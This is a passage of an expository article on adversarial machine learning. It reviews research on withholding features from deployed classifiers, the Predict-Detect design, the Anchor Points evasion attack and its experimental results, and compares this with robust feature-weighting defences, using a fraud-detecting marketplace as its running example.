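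1/2 − C(N, N/2) / 2^(N+1)

where C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the features. The share gets closer to one half as N grows, reaching 46% for 100 features, and it is exactly one half when N is odd. The slip makes little difference to their argument.

A bigger problem is that each of the paper's two measures determines the other. Every design in the table always accepts the legitimate input, so the chance that a passing probe matches it is 1/1,024 divided by the chance of passing. A design that is harder to get past by guessing therefore reveals more to a guesser who succeeds. This supports the paper's warning about tight boundaries around legitimate data, which are very hard to cross but lead successful attackers straight to that data. It doesn't show that using fewer features helps, because a majority vote on all ten does almost as well as a single feature.

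Only the last column shows a benefit. Against a majority vote, an attacker can take a rejected input with five 1s and change one of its 0s at a time. The classifier accepts each changed input, so the attacker learns that those features should be 1. Repeating this with the 1s and 0s swapped shows the same for the other five features. Against the random half, the attacker can repeat each query many times and keep only inputs that always pass. The only such input has ten 1s. With five features withheld, the attacker can learn the five that the classifier uses but has to guess the others, with a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

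That last figure again assumes the attacker guesses blindly. How much to withhold is also a trade-off, because using only one feature leaves nine for the attacker to guess but lets through half of all random probes.

### The Predict-Detect design

Sethi and Kantardzic named their version of the defence Predict-Detect, after its two models. The prediction model answers users, and a hidden detection model uses the withheld features.

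The operator ranks the features by how well each one separates legitimate from malicious examples. Sethi and Kantardzic do this with the F-value from analysis of variance, which compares the difference between the two classes' averages with the spread within each class. The operator then assigns the features alternately to two sets. If the marketplace ranked its features in the order account age, accounts on the device, new cards, address match, order value and checkout time, the prediction model would get account age, new cards and order value, and the detection model would get the other three.

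Dealing them out this way gives each model some of the best features, whereas a random split might put most of them on one side. Some systems have a natural split, such as those that check both a face and a fingerprint. The two sets must not overlap, and each must be good enough to support an accurate model. Correlated features need care, because a fraudster who changes a used feature may also change a withheld one. For instance, someone who buys an old account together with the phone it was opened on may improve both the account age and the device count. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest grouping correlated features before splitting them.

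The operator trains both models on the same examples but, for each one, replaces every value of the other model's features with a default such as zero. A feature that never varies can't help a model tell the classes apart, so the model should learn to ignore it. Both models can then receive the same complete input.

However, blanking features in the training data does not guarantee that f(x) = g(x_S) for every kind of model. A decision tree never splits on a constant column, and a linear model with a penalty on its weights gives no weight to a column of zeros. But a neural network starts with random weights, and training may leave the weights on a blank column unchanged, so real values in that column would later affect the answers. The operator can prevent this by blanking the same features in every query before it reaches the prediction model.

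After deployment, the detection model also classifies every order but never blocks one. If it did, the answer attackers receive would depend partly on its verdict, and they could probe the withheld features by submitting queries.

An order that has evaded the prediction model may still look fraudulent to the detection model, so a rise in disagreement between the models suggests an attack. For the order that arrives at time t, the system sets d_t to 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and updates a running average:

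P_t = ((N − 1)/N) · P_(t−1) + (1/N) · d_t

Here N controls how quickly the average forgets old orders. To establish what is normal, the operator divides the training data into ten parts, trains the models on nine at a time and measures their disagreement on the tenth. This gives a normal level P_ref and a standard deviation σ. The system issues a warning when

|P_t − P_ref| > θσ

where θ is now a sensitivity setting, which Sethi and Kantardzic usually put at 3.

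Suppose the marketplace's models normally disagree on 4% of orders, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The warning level is then 7%. If N is 500 and an attack raises disagreement to 30% of incoming orders, the running average will typically pass 7% after about 62 orders. By then the system has already returned answers for all of those orders, so it can only limit the damage.

A smaller attack may not trigger the warning. Even if the models disagreed on every attack order, such orders could make up about 3% of the total before the average settled at 7%, though random variation might set off a warning sooner. Commonly used methods for drift detection, the general task of noticing changes in incoming data, also miss some patterns of change, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed.

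Sethi and colleagues describe earlier work by Smutz and Stavrou (2016) that used disagreement within a group of models to look for malicious PDF files. But if all of those models contribute to the answers, a patient attacker can learn to construct inputs on which they agree. Predict-Detect is meant to prevent this by hiding one side of the comparison from attackers.

### Confirming an attack and recovering

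A warning may be a false alarm. In December, for example, many honest customers send presents to other people's addresses, and that alone may be enough to make the detection model start to disagree with the prediction model. So after a warning, the system collects a batch of new orders and pays experts to label them. If the prediction model's accuracy on these orders is more than θ standard deviations below its normal level, the system treats the attack as confirmed and retrains both models on the new labels. Otherwise, it keeps the old models.

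When attacks are rare, a random batch of orders will be mostly honest and provide little information about the attack for training the models. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore propose using up to half of the labelling budget on orders where the models disagree, and the rest on orders where they agree. Fraudulent orders should be more common among the disagreements, which serve as a honeypot.

The operator also has to decide whether to keep the same split of features when retraining. Keeping it leaves the same features withheld, but some features may have become more or less useful since the operator ranked them. A fresh split can produce better models, but it may move some withheld features into the prediction model, where attackers can probe them. If the operator changes the split over several rounds of retraining, an attacker could combine what each version revealed. Sethi and Kantardzic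 found no documented attack of this kind, but they still advise keeping the old split as long as it gives acceptable accuracy.

That may not be long if the attackers are skilled. If fraudsters have learned to match honest customers in account age, new cards and order value, retraining on those three features won't separate them. The marketplace then has to move another feature, perhaps the device count, from the detection model to the prediction model, where fraudsters can start learning about it too. With three features in reserve, it can do this at most three times.

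## What did experiments with withheld features find?

In the experiments published so far, withholding half the features made attacks easier to detect but did not make a classifier harder to evade. The evidence comes from the Louisville group's two 2018 papers. In one, Sethi and colleagues attacked classifiers that could not respond and examined the inputs that evaded them. In the other, Sethi and Kantardzic ran Predict-Detect on long streams of inputs to test whether it would detect an attack and recover.

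### The Anchor Points attack

Both papers use the Anchor Points attack, which Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, set out in full. The attacker submits random inputs until the classifier accepts one, which took between 3 and 50 tries on average, depending on the data. This first accepted input is the seed. The attacker then makes 1,000 probes, each a copy of an already accepted input with random noise added to every feature. The accepted probes are the anchor points. On features that run from 0 to 1, the typical size of the noise is

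0.1 + 0.4 × (share of probes accepted so far)

so the attacker strays further when more of the probes succeed.

Finally, the attacker makes 2,000 attack inputs without checking them against the classifier. Each is a random point on the line between two anchor points, with a little noise added. If the marketplace accepted a $50 order from a 400-day-old account and a $90 order from a 700-day-old one, the attacker might send a $70 order from a 550-day-old account. A linear classifier that accepts two inputs also accepts everything between them, so only the noise can make such an attack fail.

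On average, 97.7% of the attack inputs got past linear classifiers trained on ten public data sets. At least 99% got past models hosted by Google's prediction service on each of the three data sets tried. The attack did worst against a decision tree that detected spam, which only 8% of the inputs got past. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute this to the tree's reliance on a few key features, which random noise tends to miss. They also tried an attack that trains a surrogate first, and 91.2% of its inputs passed on average. On one data set, the surrogate labelled only 42% of the original data correctly, yet 99% of the attack inputs passed, so an attacker can evade a classifier without having a good copy of it.

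Sethi and colleagues added a filter to make a high-confidence version of the attack. After probing, the attacker trains 50 linear support vector machines on the probes and the classifier's outputs, each using a random half of the features. (A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them.) The attacker builds the attack only from probes on which at least 45 of the 50 models agree. The filter needs no extra queries because the attacker runs these models privately.

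### Effective attack rate and adversarial margin density

The effective attack rate is the share of attack inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts:

effective attack rate = accepted attack inputs / all attack inputs

The second measure, adversarial margin density or AMD, concerns only the inputs that got through. To calculate it, the researchers train another 50 linear support vector machines, this time on the operator's original training data, again giving each a random half of the features. For an input x, let p_L(x) be the share of these models that vote "legitimate" and p_M(x) the share that vote "malicious". The input lies in the margin if the vote is fairly close:

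S(x) = 1 if |p_L(x) − p_M(x)| ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If E is the set of attack inputs that the deployed classifier accepted, then

AMD = (1/|E|) · Σ S(x), summed over every x in E

AMD is the share of successful attack inputs on which the models are divided. A vote of 30 to 20 counts as divided because the difference is 0.2, while a vote of 40 to 10 has a difference of 0.6 and does not count. A low AMD usually means that the attacker got most of the features right at once. But an input that nearly all 50 models classify as malicious also does not count, although it would be the easiest kind to catch, so AMD can understate how easy an attack is to detect.

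### Attacks on classifiers that use every feature

Sethi and colleagues first tested one-class models, which learn the region that legitimate examples occupy and reject everything outside it. They compared these with ordinary two-class models on three data sets. On artificial data with ten features, the one-class model let through 4% of the attack inputs and the two-class model let through 99%. The gap was smaller on the other two data sets, and averaged 46 percentage points. However, the few attack inputs that passed the one-class model gave no sign of being attacks. Its AMD was zero on all three data sets, compared with 0.14 to 0.85 for the two-class model.

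The same experiment suggests that a simpler defence than withholding features might work. To measure how closely attacks imitated legitimate data, the researchers counted the attack inputs that a one-class model would accept. When the deployed classifier was the two-class model, the one-class model accepted at most 10% of them. An operator who secretly ran a one-class model on all the features would therefore have caught at least 90% of these attacks without withholding any features from the deployed classifier. However, the researchers did not test this defence, and these attacks were unfiltered. They also could not train accurate one-class models on their other data sets.

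These figures may also be unreliable. The deployed one-class model and the one used to measure imitation are reported to have identical settings, so they should have accepted about the same share of attacks. But on the ten-feature data, the deployed model accepted 4% and the other accepted 67%.

The main tests used five small data sets. One is artificial and has 500 examples. The others cover mouse movements by people and bots (labelled CAPTCHA), legitimate and phishing web pages, and two pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit in each pair treated as malicious. The largest set has 11,055 examples and 46 features. The deployed classifier was a majority vote of 50 linear support vector machines, each using half of the features. The researchers averaged their results over 30 repetitions.

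Against classifiers that could use every feature, AMD averaged 0.50 under the plain Anchor Points attack and 0.12 under the high-confidence version, which filters the attacker's probes. Filtering therefore made the attack harder to notice. It also made the attack more successful, raising the attack rate from between 93% and 99.6% to 99.9% on every data set.

### Attacks on classifiers with half the features withheld

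The researchers then deleted a random half of the features, trained the classifier on the rest and repeated the high-confidence attack. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result with all features, then with half withheld. The last column shows how often the attack inputs also fooled a model trained only on the withheld half.

| Data set | Training accuracy | Effective attack rate | AMD | Attacks that fool a model on the withheld features |
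|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% → 100% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 67% |
| CAPTCHA | 100% → 100% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.002 → 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing | 93.1% → 89.4% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% → 95.1% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.22 → 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% → 94.9% | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 32% |

Withholding features did not reduce evasion, as about 99% of the attack inputs passed with or without it. It did make the attacks more visible, raising AMD by 0.28 on average, which made up for about three-quarters of the fall that the filter had caused.

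A hidden model trained on the withheld features would have caught about a third of the attack inputs on the first two data sets, half on the phishing data and two-thirds on the digits. That may be enough to show that something is wrong, but switching to the hidden model would not stop the attacks, because it would still miss between a third and two-thirds of them. The operator would have to retrain, which Sethi and colleagues did not try in this paper. They inferred from the higher AMD that recovery would be easier.

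Withholding features lowered accuracy by only 0 to 4.6 percentage points, but these are training accuracies, and a classifier usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. The artificial data was also constructed with its two classes ten standard deviations apart on every feature, so any one feature is enough to tell them apart, and withholding the others doesn't lower accuracy.

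The other 2018 paper gives better evidence on accuracy because Sethi and Kantardzic tested their models on examples left out of training. They ranked the features in each of five security data sets and dealt them into two halves. A model trained on the weaker half was 0.1 to 4.2 points less accurate than one trained on all the features, and the loss was at most one point on every data set except phishing. When they split the 499 features of each of two spam data sets into ten separate groups, a model trained on any one group was within ten points of the full model's accuracy. Many features in these data sets evidently carry much the same information.

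The rise in AMD is harder to interpret because the 50 models that measure it use the withheld features. If an attacker has no information about half the features and gets them wrong, models that use those features will disagree more. The experiment shows how large the rise is, but some rise was almost guaranteed. The researchers also do not report how often honest inputs fall in the margin. An AMD of 0.56 would be a clear warning if the models disagreed on 2% of honest web pages, but much less so if they disagreed on 40%.

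### How the attacker's seeds affect the result

How wrong the attacker's values for the withheld features are depends partly on the seed. Sethi and colleagues do not say how they chose their seeds, but they kept the attack settings of Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), who drew seeds at random from the whole feature space. If the later experiments did the same, the withheld features had random values from the start, and the attacker could not use the classifier's answers to correct them. On the artificial data, where the two classes mirror each other, random values should fool the hidden model about half the time. The attack fooled it 67% of the time, for no obvious reason, though the average over all five data sets was 49%.

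As Sethi and colleagues suggested in *'Security Theater'*, a real attacker could do better by starting from a legitimate input, because its withheld features already have natural values. But the attack's noise would probably scramble those values. In the 2017 experiments, the attack inputs had a standard deviation between 0.215 and 0.233 on features running from 0 to 1, close to the 0.24 that evenly spread random numbers would give if mixed in pairs in the same way.

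The simulated attacker is therefore sophisticated about the features the classifier uses but careless about the others. Neither 2018 paper tests an attacker who leaves a feature alone when changing it doesn't affect the classifier's answer. The hidden model might catch far fewer attacks from such an attacker.

### Predict-Detect on a stream of inputs

To test detection and recovery directly, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, half legitimate and half malicious. After 1,000 inputs, the attacker began probing, mixing the probes thinly among ordinary malicious inputs to avoid notice. After 10,000 inputs, high-confidence attacks replaced all the malicious inputs, while the legitimate inputs stayed the same. They used four of the five data sets, excluding the one for digits 1 and 7, and averaged the results over ten runs.

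The experiments compared two versions of Predict-Detect with three other systems. One version kept the same split of features when it retrained, and the other made a new split. Of the other systems, one never retrained, one received the true label of every input as soon as it had classified it, and the third was MD3, the group's earlier detector. MD3 monitors unlabelled inputs and issues a warning when more of them than usual fall in the margin. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream.

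| Data set | Never retrained | Every input labelled | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, fresh split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| CAPTCHA | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Phishing | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% |

A classifier that was perfect before the attack and accepted every malicious input afterwards would score 75%, so the scores in the first column indicate almost complete failure once the attack began. MD3 did no better because it never detected the attack. Both versions of Predict-Detect detected it on every data set, using labels for 2.5% to 5% of the stream, or 500 to 1,000 inputs. The version that kept its split sometimes needed more labels because of false alarms.

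The paper describes the detection delay only as similar to that of the fully labelled system, but its accuracy figures can be used to calculate an upper limit. On the CAPTCHA data, the version with the same split misclassified 2.6% of the stream, or 520 inputs. Half of the traffic was malicious, and nearly every malicious input passed until the system retrained. Even if all 520 errors came between the start of the attack and retraining, that period lasted no more than about 1,050 inputs. The system spent 500 of those collecting examples for labelling, so on average the warning came within about 550 inputs of the start of the attack.

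The paper does not report accuracy after recovery separately either, but assuming that the classifier made no errors in the first half of the stream gives a lower limit. With a fresh split, accuracy from the start of the attack onwards, including the delay, was at least 83% on every data set. With the same split, which keeps the same features withheld, it was at least 95% on the CAPTCHA data but may have been as low as 71% on the artificial data. That would be a poor result, since the artificial data set is the easiest.

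The fully labelled system withheld no features, yet it recovered well from attack and was more accurate than both versions of Predict-Detect on all four data sets. In theory, retraining should have failed, because a high-confidence attack on such a system should come close to data nullification. So withholding features helped the operator notice the attack without constant labelling, and noticing it allowed the system to recover. The results don't show that withholding made retraining itself easier.

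The comparison with MD3 is less informative than it looks because the attack was in effect built to defeat MD3, and the researchers built no equivalent attack against Predict-Detect. The attacker's filter removes inputs on which an ensemble of linear support vector machines disagrees, and MD3 monitors those same inputs using the same kind of ensemble.

A fairer comparison would be with an operator who labels a few inputs at random. Labelling one input in a hundred would take 200 labels over the whole stream. Within 1,000 inputs of the start of the attack, the operator would have ten new labels and would see that the classifier had got about five of them wrong, when it normally got almost none wrong. Retraining would take another 500 labels, for a total of 700, well within the range that Predict-Detect used. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test this. Random checks would work so well here because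 half of the inputs are malicious, a share that few real services would face.

### Repeated and rarer attacks

In a longer test, the attacker probed and attacked the system five times over 100,000 inputs, starting again on each retrained model. With a fresh split, Predict-Detect signalled exactly five attacks on every data set and averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the fully labelled system and 53.4% for the one that never retrained. With the same split, it averaged 92.2% accuracy and raised one or two false alarms on three of the four data sets. Both versions remained accurate, although the simulated attacker did not combine what it learned from successive models.

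The researchers also varied the share of features they withheld. Reserving 10% of the features for the detection model instead of half barely changed accuracy but caused false alarms. The system signalled two attacks on the phishing data and three on the digits, when each had only one. They recommend reserving 25% to 50%. When they reran the test with half the features reserved for this comparison, accuracy on the artificial data was 88%, compared with 85.4% in the main test. Differences of two or three points between versions may therefore be due to chance.

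The researchers ran a smaller test of rarer attacks, mostly on the artificial data. They made 10% or 5% of the inputs malicious and halved the size of the change needed to trigger a warning, which makes false alarms more likely. They do not report how many false alarms occurred. After a warning, the system collected 500 inputs but could label only some of them, so the researchers studied which ones it should choose.

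When 5% of inputs were malicious and 25 inputs could be labelled, choosing them at random found one malicious example on average. Predict-Detect's method, which favours inputs where its two models disagree, found 12. The F-measure, which combines the share of malicious inputs caught with the share of rejected inputs that were malicious, rose from 0.66 to 0.84. When 10% of inputs were malicious, it rose from 0.65 to 0.86.

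These gains of about 0.2 look real because they are well above the noise. When the system could label all 500 inputs, the two methods had to choose the same ones, and their scores still differed by up to 0.05, a rough measure of the noise. The gains are probably the best evidence that a hidden model helps with recovery, since it finds the examples that retraining needs. However, the marketplace's fraud rate might be far below 5%, and the experiments did not test rates that low.

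### Later work

As of December 2026, there is no known independent replication of either set of experiments, and no known test of Predict-Detect on a live service. A later paper on a related problem, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, considers an attacker who injects false data to imitate a change, so that the system adapts to it. The paper reports that existing detectors cannot tell such a change from a real one. Predict-Detect gets labels from experts before it retrains, which should give some protection, but an attacker could still waste the operator's labelling budget by provoking false alarms.

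*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution. It re-evaluated commonly used drift detectors on varied data streams and found that published rankings often changed substantially under stricter evaluation. It concluded that adding more data sets would not help if the rules of the comparison remained unclear. For Predict-Detect, that would mean settling in advance how many false alarms each competing detector may raise and how many labels it may use, and letting the attacker adapt to each detector.

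## How does this differ from making a classifier robust by giving it more features?

Withholding features is the opposite of the usual advice for making a classifier hard to evade, which is to use many informative features and depend heavily on none of them. An attacker then has to change many things at once. Each change requires effort, and too many changes make a malicious program or a fraudulent order useless to the attacker.

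### Spreading the weight

Suppose the marketplace converts its six features into warning signs that are either present or absent, such as an account less than a month old. The classifier adds up the weights of the signs present and rejects any order that scores more than 5. The weights total 12 and a typical fraudulent order shows every sign, so the fraudster has to remove signs with a combined weight of at least 7.

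| Weights | Fewest changes needed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New cards 7, the other five signs 1 each | 1 | 5 |
| All six signs 2 each | 4 | 4 |
| Three signs 4 each, the other three withheld | 2 | 4 |

With even weights, the fraudster has to make four changes instead of one. Withholding three signs reduces that number to two, although the remaining weights are still even.

More generally, if an order scores s and the classifier accepts anything up to t, the fewest changes needed is the smallest k for which

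w₍₁₎ + w₍₂₎ + … + w₍ₖ₎ ≥ s − t

where w₍₁₎ is the largest weight among the signs present, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. If no weight is larger than M, the attacker needs at least (s − t)/M changes.

Ordinary training aims for accuracy on past data, which often produces uneven weights. If a new card was enough to identify nearly every past fraud, that feature will get most of the weight. To avoid this, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained against an imaginary opponent who deletes from each training example the few features whose loss does the most harm. Their method chooses the weights that do best in this worst case. With the first set of weights in the table, one deletion lowers the fraudulent order's score to 5, and the order passes. The even weights still reject it after three deletions, with a score of 6.

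Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, kept the weights as even as possible during training. Battista Biggio and others got a similar effect in 2010 by training many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averaging their outputs. Classifiers trained without the dominant feature have to rely on other features. The average of several linear classifiers is a linear classifier with their average weights, so the dominant feature ends up with a smaller share of the total weight.

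Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, gave this approach a firmer mathematical basis. They measured how far an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score per changed feature. When the features are yes-or-no and the attacker changes K of them,

drop in score / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

where the weights run from largest to smallest in absolute value. A cap on the largest weight therefore limits what any one change can achieve. This is also where the number of features comes in. If the absolute weights of d features add up to 1, the largest cannot be smaller than 1/d, so having more features allows a lower cap.

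Demontis and colleagues added such a cap to a support vector machine and tested it on Drebin, a detector that looks for permissions, system calls and network addresses in Android apps. They set each classifier to reject 1% of harmless apps and simulated an attacker who knew all the weights. The plain classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes per malicious app, while the capped classifier's fell that far after fifteen. Without an attack, the capped classifier's detection rate was slightly lower than the plain one's. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the plain classifier, about 1 in an averaged ensemble of the kind Biggio proposed, and 0.5 in the capped classifier.

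All of these classifiers had the same 10,000 features, so the improvement came from how they used the features, not from having more of them. Adding features would not make a classifier harder to evade if it gave them almost no weight.

Evenly spread weights don't guarantee security either. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in 2015), Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between the evenness of their weights and the average number of changes needed to evade them. They suggest that this is because evenness ignores what the data look like. At the marketplace, a fraudulent order with only three of the six signs scores 6 under even weights, and removing any one sign gets it accepted. An operator therefore can't judge security from the weights alone. This doesn't contradict Demontis and colleagues,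 who chose their caps by simulating attacks on real data.

### Does using fewer features make evasion easier?

If a classifier weights its features perfectly evenly, halving the number of features should roughly halve the number of changes an attacker needs. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) found a drop that was much less than proportional in classifiers trained to tell handwritten sevens from nines. Fooling the classifier that used all 784 pixels took about three times as much total change as fooling one that used only ten.

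In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on Drebin's data, which has 545,333 features. They simulated an attacker who had full knowledge of each network and could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, but could not change the app's code. About 62% of the malware that the network had detected then evaded detection. When the researchers retrained the network on only the 233,727 manifest features, the figure rose to 99%.

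That result is weaker evidence against withholding features than it looks, because the restriction removed exactly the features that the attacker could not change and left the new network relying entirely on the one file under the attacker's control. Demontis and colleagues tried the same restriction for a different reason, which was that malware authors can't easily delete manifest entries. Their classifier detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

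Other results from Grosse and colleagues suggest that the choice of features matters more than the number. They ranked the features by mutual information with the malicious-or-harmless label and trained networks on only the highest-ranked. With up to 1,600 features, at least 70% of the malware got through, after an average of 12.5 added entries instead of about 15. With about 1,700 features, roughly 60% got through, much the same as with the full set. Dropping 99.7% of the features therefore made little difference, even though dropping 57% made the network almost defenceless.

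The second comparison is shaky, because networks with similar numbers of features gave very different results. Most of the other reductions that Grosse and colleagues tried made evasion easier. Networks trained on the least informative features had an average evasion rate of 82%. Dropping rare features lowered the evasion rate by around 8% in one case, but did not do so consistently. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend reducing features as a defence, though they did not rule out that a more careful selection might work.

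*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compares large and small feature sets more directly, in an appendix. The attacker has the training data and knows which features are most common in harmless files. The attacker adds these features to a malicious file, starting with the most common, and queries the classifier until it labels the file harmless.

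| Data | Evasion with all features | Evasion with 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Android apps (58,975 features) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Windows programs (22,761 features) | 99.5% | 100% |

Rashid and Such conclude from this that the number of features does not affect their results. The direction of the differences agrees with the usual advice, but each test had only about 230 malware files, so the differences amount to about three files in one test and one in the other. The attack also succeeded so often against the full networks that its success rate could hardly rise. Any advantage from extra features ought to appear in the number of changes each file needed to get through, but they report only how many files got through. The experiment does show that tens of thousands of features give little protection by themselves when nothing forces the network to spread its weight across them.

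A smaller feature set can also let an attacker swap one feature for another. If a spam filter counts the word "cheap" but not "inexpensive", a spammer can make the same offer without raising the message's score. This is feature cross-substitution, the subject of a 2014 paper by Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik. Zhang and colleagues cite it among the studies that found that selecting features can make evasion easier.

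Bao and colleagues regard most such swaps as a minor problem. They argue that if engineers choose the original features sensibly and drop only redundant or unimportant ones, the dropped features will probably be of little use to an attacker. This reasonably defends pruning but not withholding, because withheld features are informative. At the marketplace, a fraudster who learns that adding five cards to one account gets orders rejected might open five accounts on the same phone and add one card to each, which would work because the deployed classifier ignores how many accounts share a device.

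If the marketplace has stopped recording the device count, the swap leaves no trace. If it still records the count but withholds it from the deployed classifier, the swap makes the fraud easier for the hidden model to detect, because the number of accounts on the phone has gone up by four.

### When a smaller set does better

A smaller set can be harder to evade if the operator chooses it with the attacker in mind. Zhang and colleagues select features by maximising

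accuracy without an attack + λ × average number of changes needed to evade

where λ sets how much security counts relative to accuracy. One version of their method starts with no features and tries adding each candidate in turn. For each one, it retrains the classifier and simulates attacks on it. It keeps the candidate with the best combined score and then repeats the process until the set is large enough.

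Zhang and colleagues tested this on a spam filter with 500 candidate words and an attacker who could change up to 20 words per message. For the set sizes they reported, from 100 to 400 words, the filter detected significantly more of the altered spam when its words were chosen for resistance to attack as well as accuracy than when they were chosen for accuracy alone. Without an attack, there was no significant difference. A second test, on malicious PDF files, gave similar results, though fewer of the differences were statistically significant. Both tests compared sets of the same size, so they don't show whether using fewer features helps, only that it helps to choose them with attacks in mind.

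In the PDF test, the attacker could add content to a file but not remove any. The method responded by favouring features that tend to have higher values in malware, since adding more of these does not make a file look harmless. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built a whole defence on this idea. They train on all features but don't allow any negative weights, so that evidence of harmlessness cannot lower a file's score. The classifier rejects a file when

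w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ |b|, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and every xᵢ ≥ 0

where |b| is a threshold set in training. An attacker who can only add features can only raise the left side. This reduced successful evasion to almost zero for malware and exactly zero for spam. The classifier does lose some accuracy, because it can no longer count anything in a file's favour, and the defence does not stop an attacker who can remove incriminating content or rewrite the program.

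In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked for "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack. For example, if a malicious PDF works by running a script when opened, the entry that launches the script is a conserved feature. The researchers found only eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by the detector SL2013. They tested the detector with EvadeML, an attack that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF and runs the results to check that they still do harm.

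The original detector withstood the attack on 16% of the test files, while one trained on the eight conserved features alone withstood it on all of them. A detector trained on eight features chosen by a standard statistical method, only three of which were conserved, did poorly, so the improvement did not come from the number of features.

The eight-feature detector was too inaccurate to use, though. When Tong and colleagues set it to reject 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. Detectors based only on conserved features also failed against other attacks. A feature is conserved only as long as the operator can measure it reliably. One attack evaded one of these detectors every time by writing important keywords in a different character code, which the feature-extraction software did not recognise.

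Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features. They retrained SL2013 on simulated attacks that could change any feature except the conserved ones, and the new detector withstood EvadeML on 87% of the test files. Retraining without that restriction had reached only 62%. On PDFRate, another PDF detector, the restricted method withstood 98% of the keyword attacks that had defeated a version using only the conserved features.

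PDFRate also shows how little the number of features may matter. It withstood EvadeML on 2% of the test files when it used 135 features as ordinary numbers, and on all the files when the researchers reduced each feature to zero or non-zero.

Bao and colleagues go further and argue that earlier researchers were wrong to conclude that feature selection weakens security. They object to comparing total changes between classifiers with different input sizes, since the same change is a larger share of a smaller input. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the largest change an attacker had to make to any single pixel was ten times as great when the classifier used ten pixels as when it used 784. They report that the total change per available pixel was four times as great, but their totals imply a factor of about 26.

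Whether this helps the defender depends on what limits the attacker. A fraudster pays for each change and doesn't care what fraction of the marketplace's features it represents. But for an attacker trying to stay inconspicuous, a large change to one feature may well be a problem. Bao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between attack inputs and normal ones grew rapidly as they removed features, and concluded that attacks would be easier to detect. However, the distance between one set of normal inputs and another grew at about the same rate, so attacks stood out by roughly the same multiple of normal variation. This weakens the conclusion considerably.

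Cutting their classifiers to ten features also lowered accuracy by about 4.5% on digits and 6% on ransomware, but only 0.3% on PDF malware.

### Where the disagreement lies

The arguments for adding features and for withholding some conflict less than they appear to. Neither side claims that choosing a smaller set of features without considering the attacker makes evasion harder. They disagree about what should happen after an attacker evades the classifier. The marketplace with six equally weighted signs is an example of this difference.

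| Design | Fewest changes needed to pass | Warning signs left after those changes | Warning signs left after full imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six signs used | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three used, three discarded | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three used, three withheld | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Here, full imitation means matching honest customers on every sign the classifier uses. The table counts only signs the marketplace still records, and assumes that the fraudster does not change the withheld signs.

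Discarding features is the worst choice in every column. Grosse and colleagues tested this choice, as did Rashid and Such. Their results are good evidence about the first column but have no bearing on the other two, because they kept no second model that used the dropped features. Using all six signs delays an attack the most, while withholding three gives the operator the most evidence for noticing the attack and retraining.

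How much the delay helps depends on the attacker. A targeted attacker wants to change a particular input as little as possible, and Demontis and colleagues showed that spreading the weight across features can force several times as many changes. An indiscriminate attacker has no particular input to stay close to, so extra changes matter less. The Louisville group's high-confidence attack evaded an ensemble much like Biggio's almost every time, though it would have been more constrained if it had needed to keep a piece of malware working.

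Demontis and colleagues also encountered data nullification. Once their simulated malware imitated harmless apps in many features, no learning method could have separated the two well. They attributed this to the choice of features rather than the classifier, and recommended designing features that are harder to manipulate. Sethi and Kantardzic would instead withhold some features.

Both approaches depend on redundancy, meaning that many features carry much the same information. An operator can use each redundant feature either to spread the deployed classifier's weight more thinly or hold it back for a second model. An operator who withholds half the features can still cap the weights on the other half. If the weights are even, an attacker should need about half as many changes to evade this classifier as one that caps the full set, though that may still be far more than an uncapped classifier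 would require. None of these studies tested withholding and capping together.

Conserved features, which attackers can't easily change, are poor candidates for withholding. A fraudster using a stolen card usually needs the goods to go somewhere other than the cardholder's home, so the address mismatch is hard to remove even if the fraudster knows it matters. Withholding it would let fraudulent orders through while hiding something the fraudster could do little about. The device count is a better candidate, because a fraudster who knew about it could buy another phone. Predict-Detect's standard split does not account for how easily an attacker could change each feature.

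## Can an attacker find out about the withheld features anyway?

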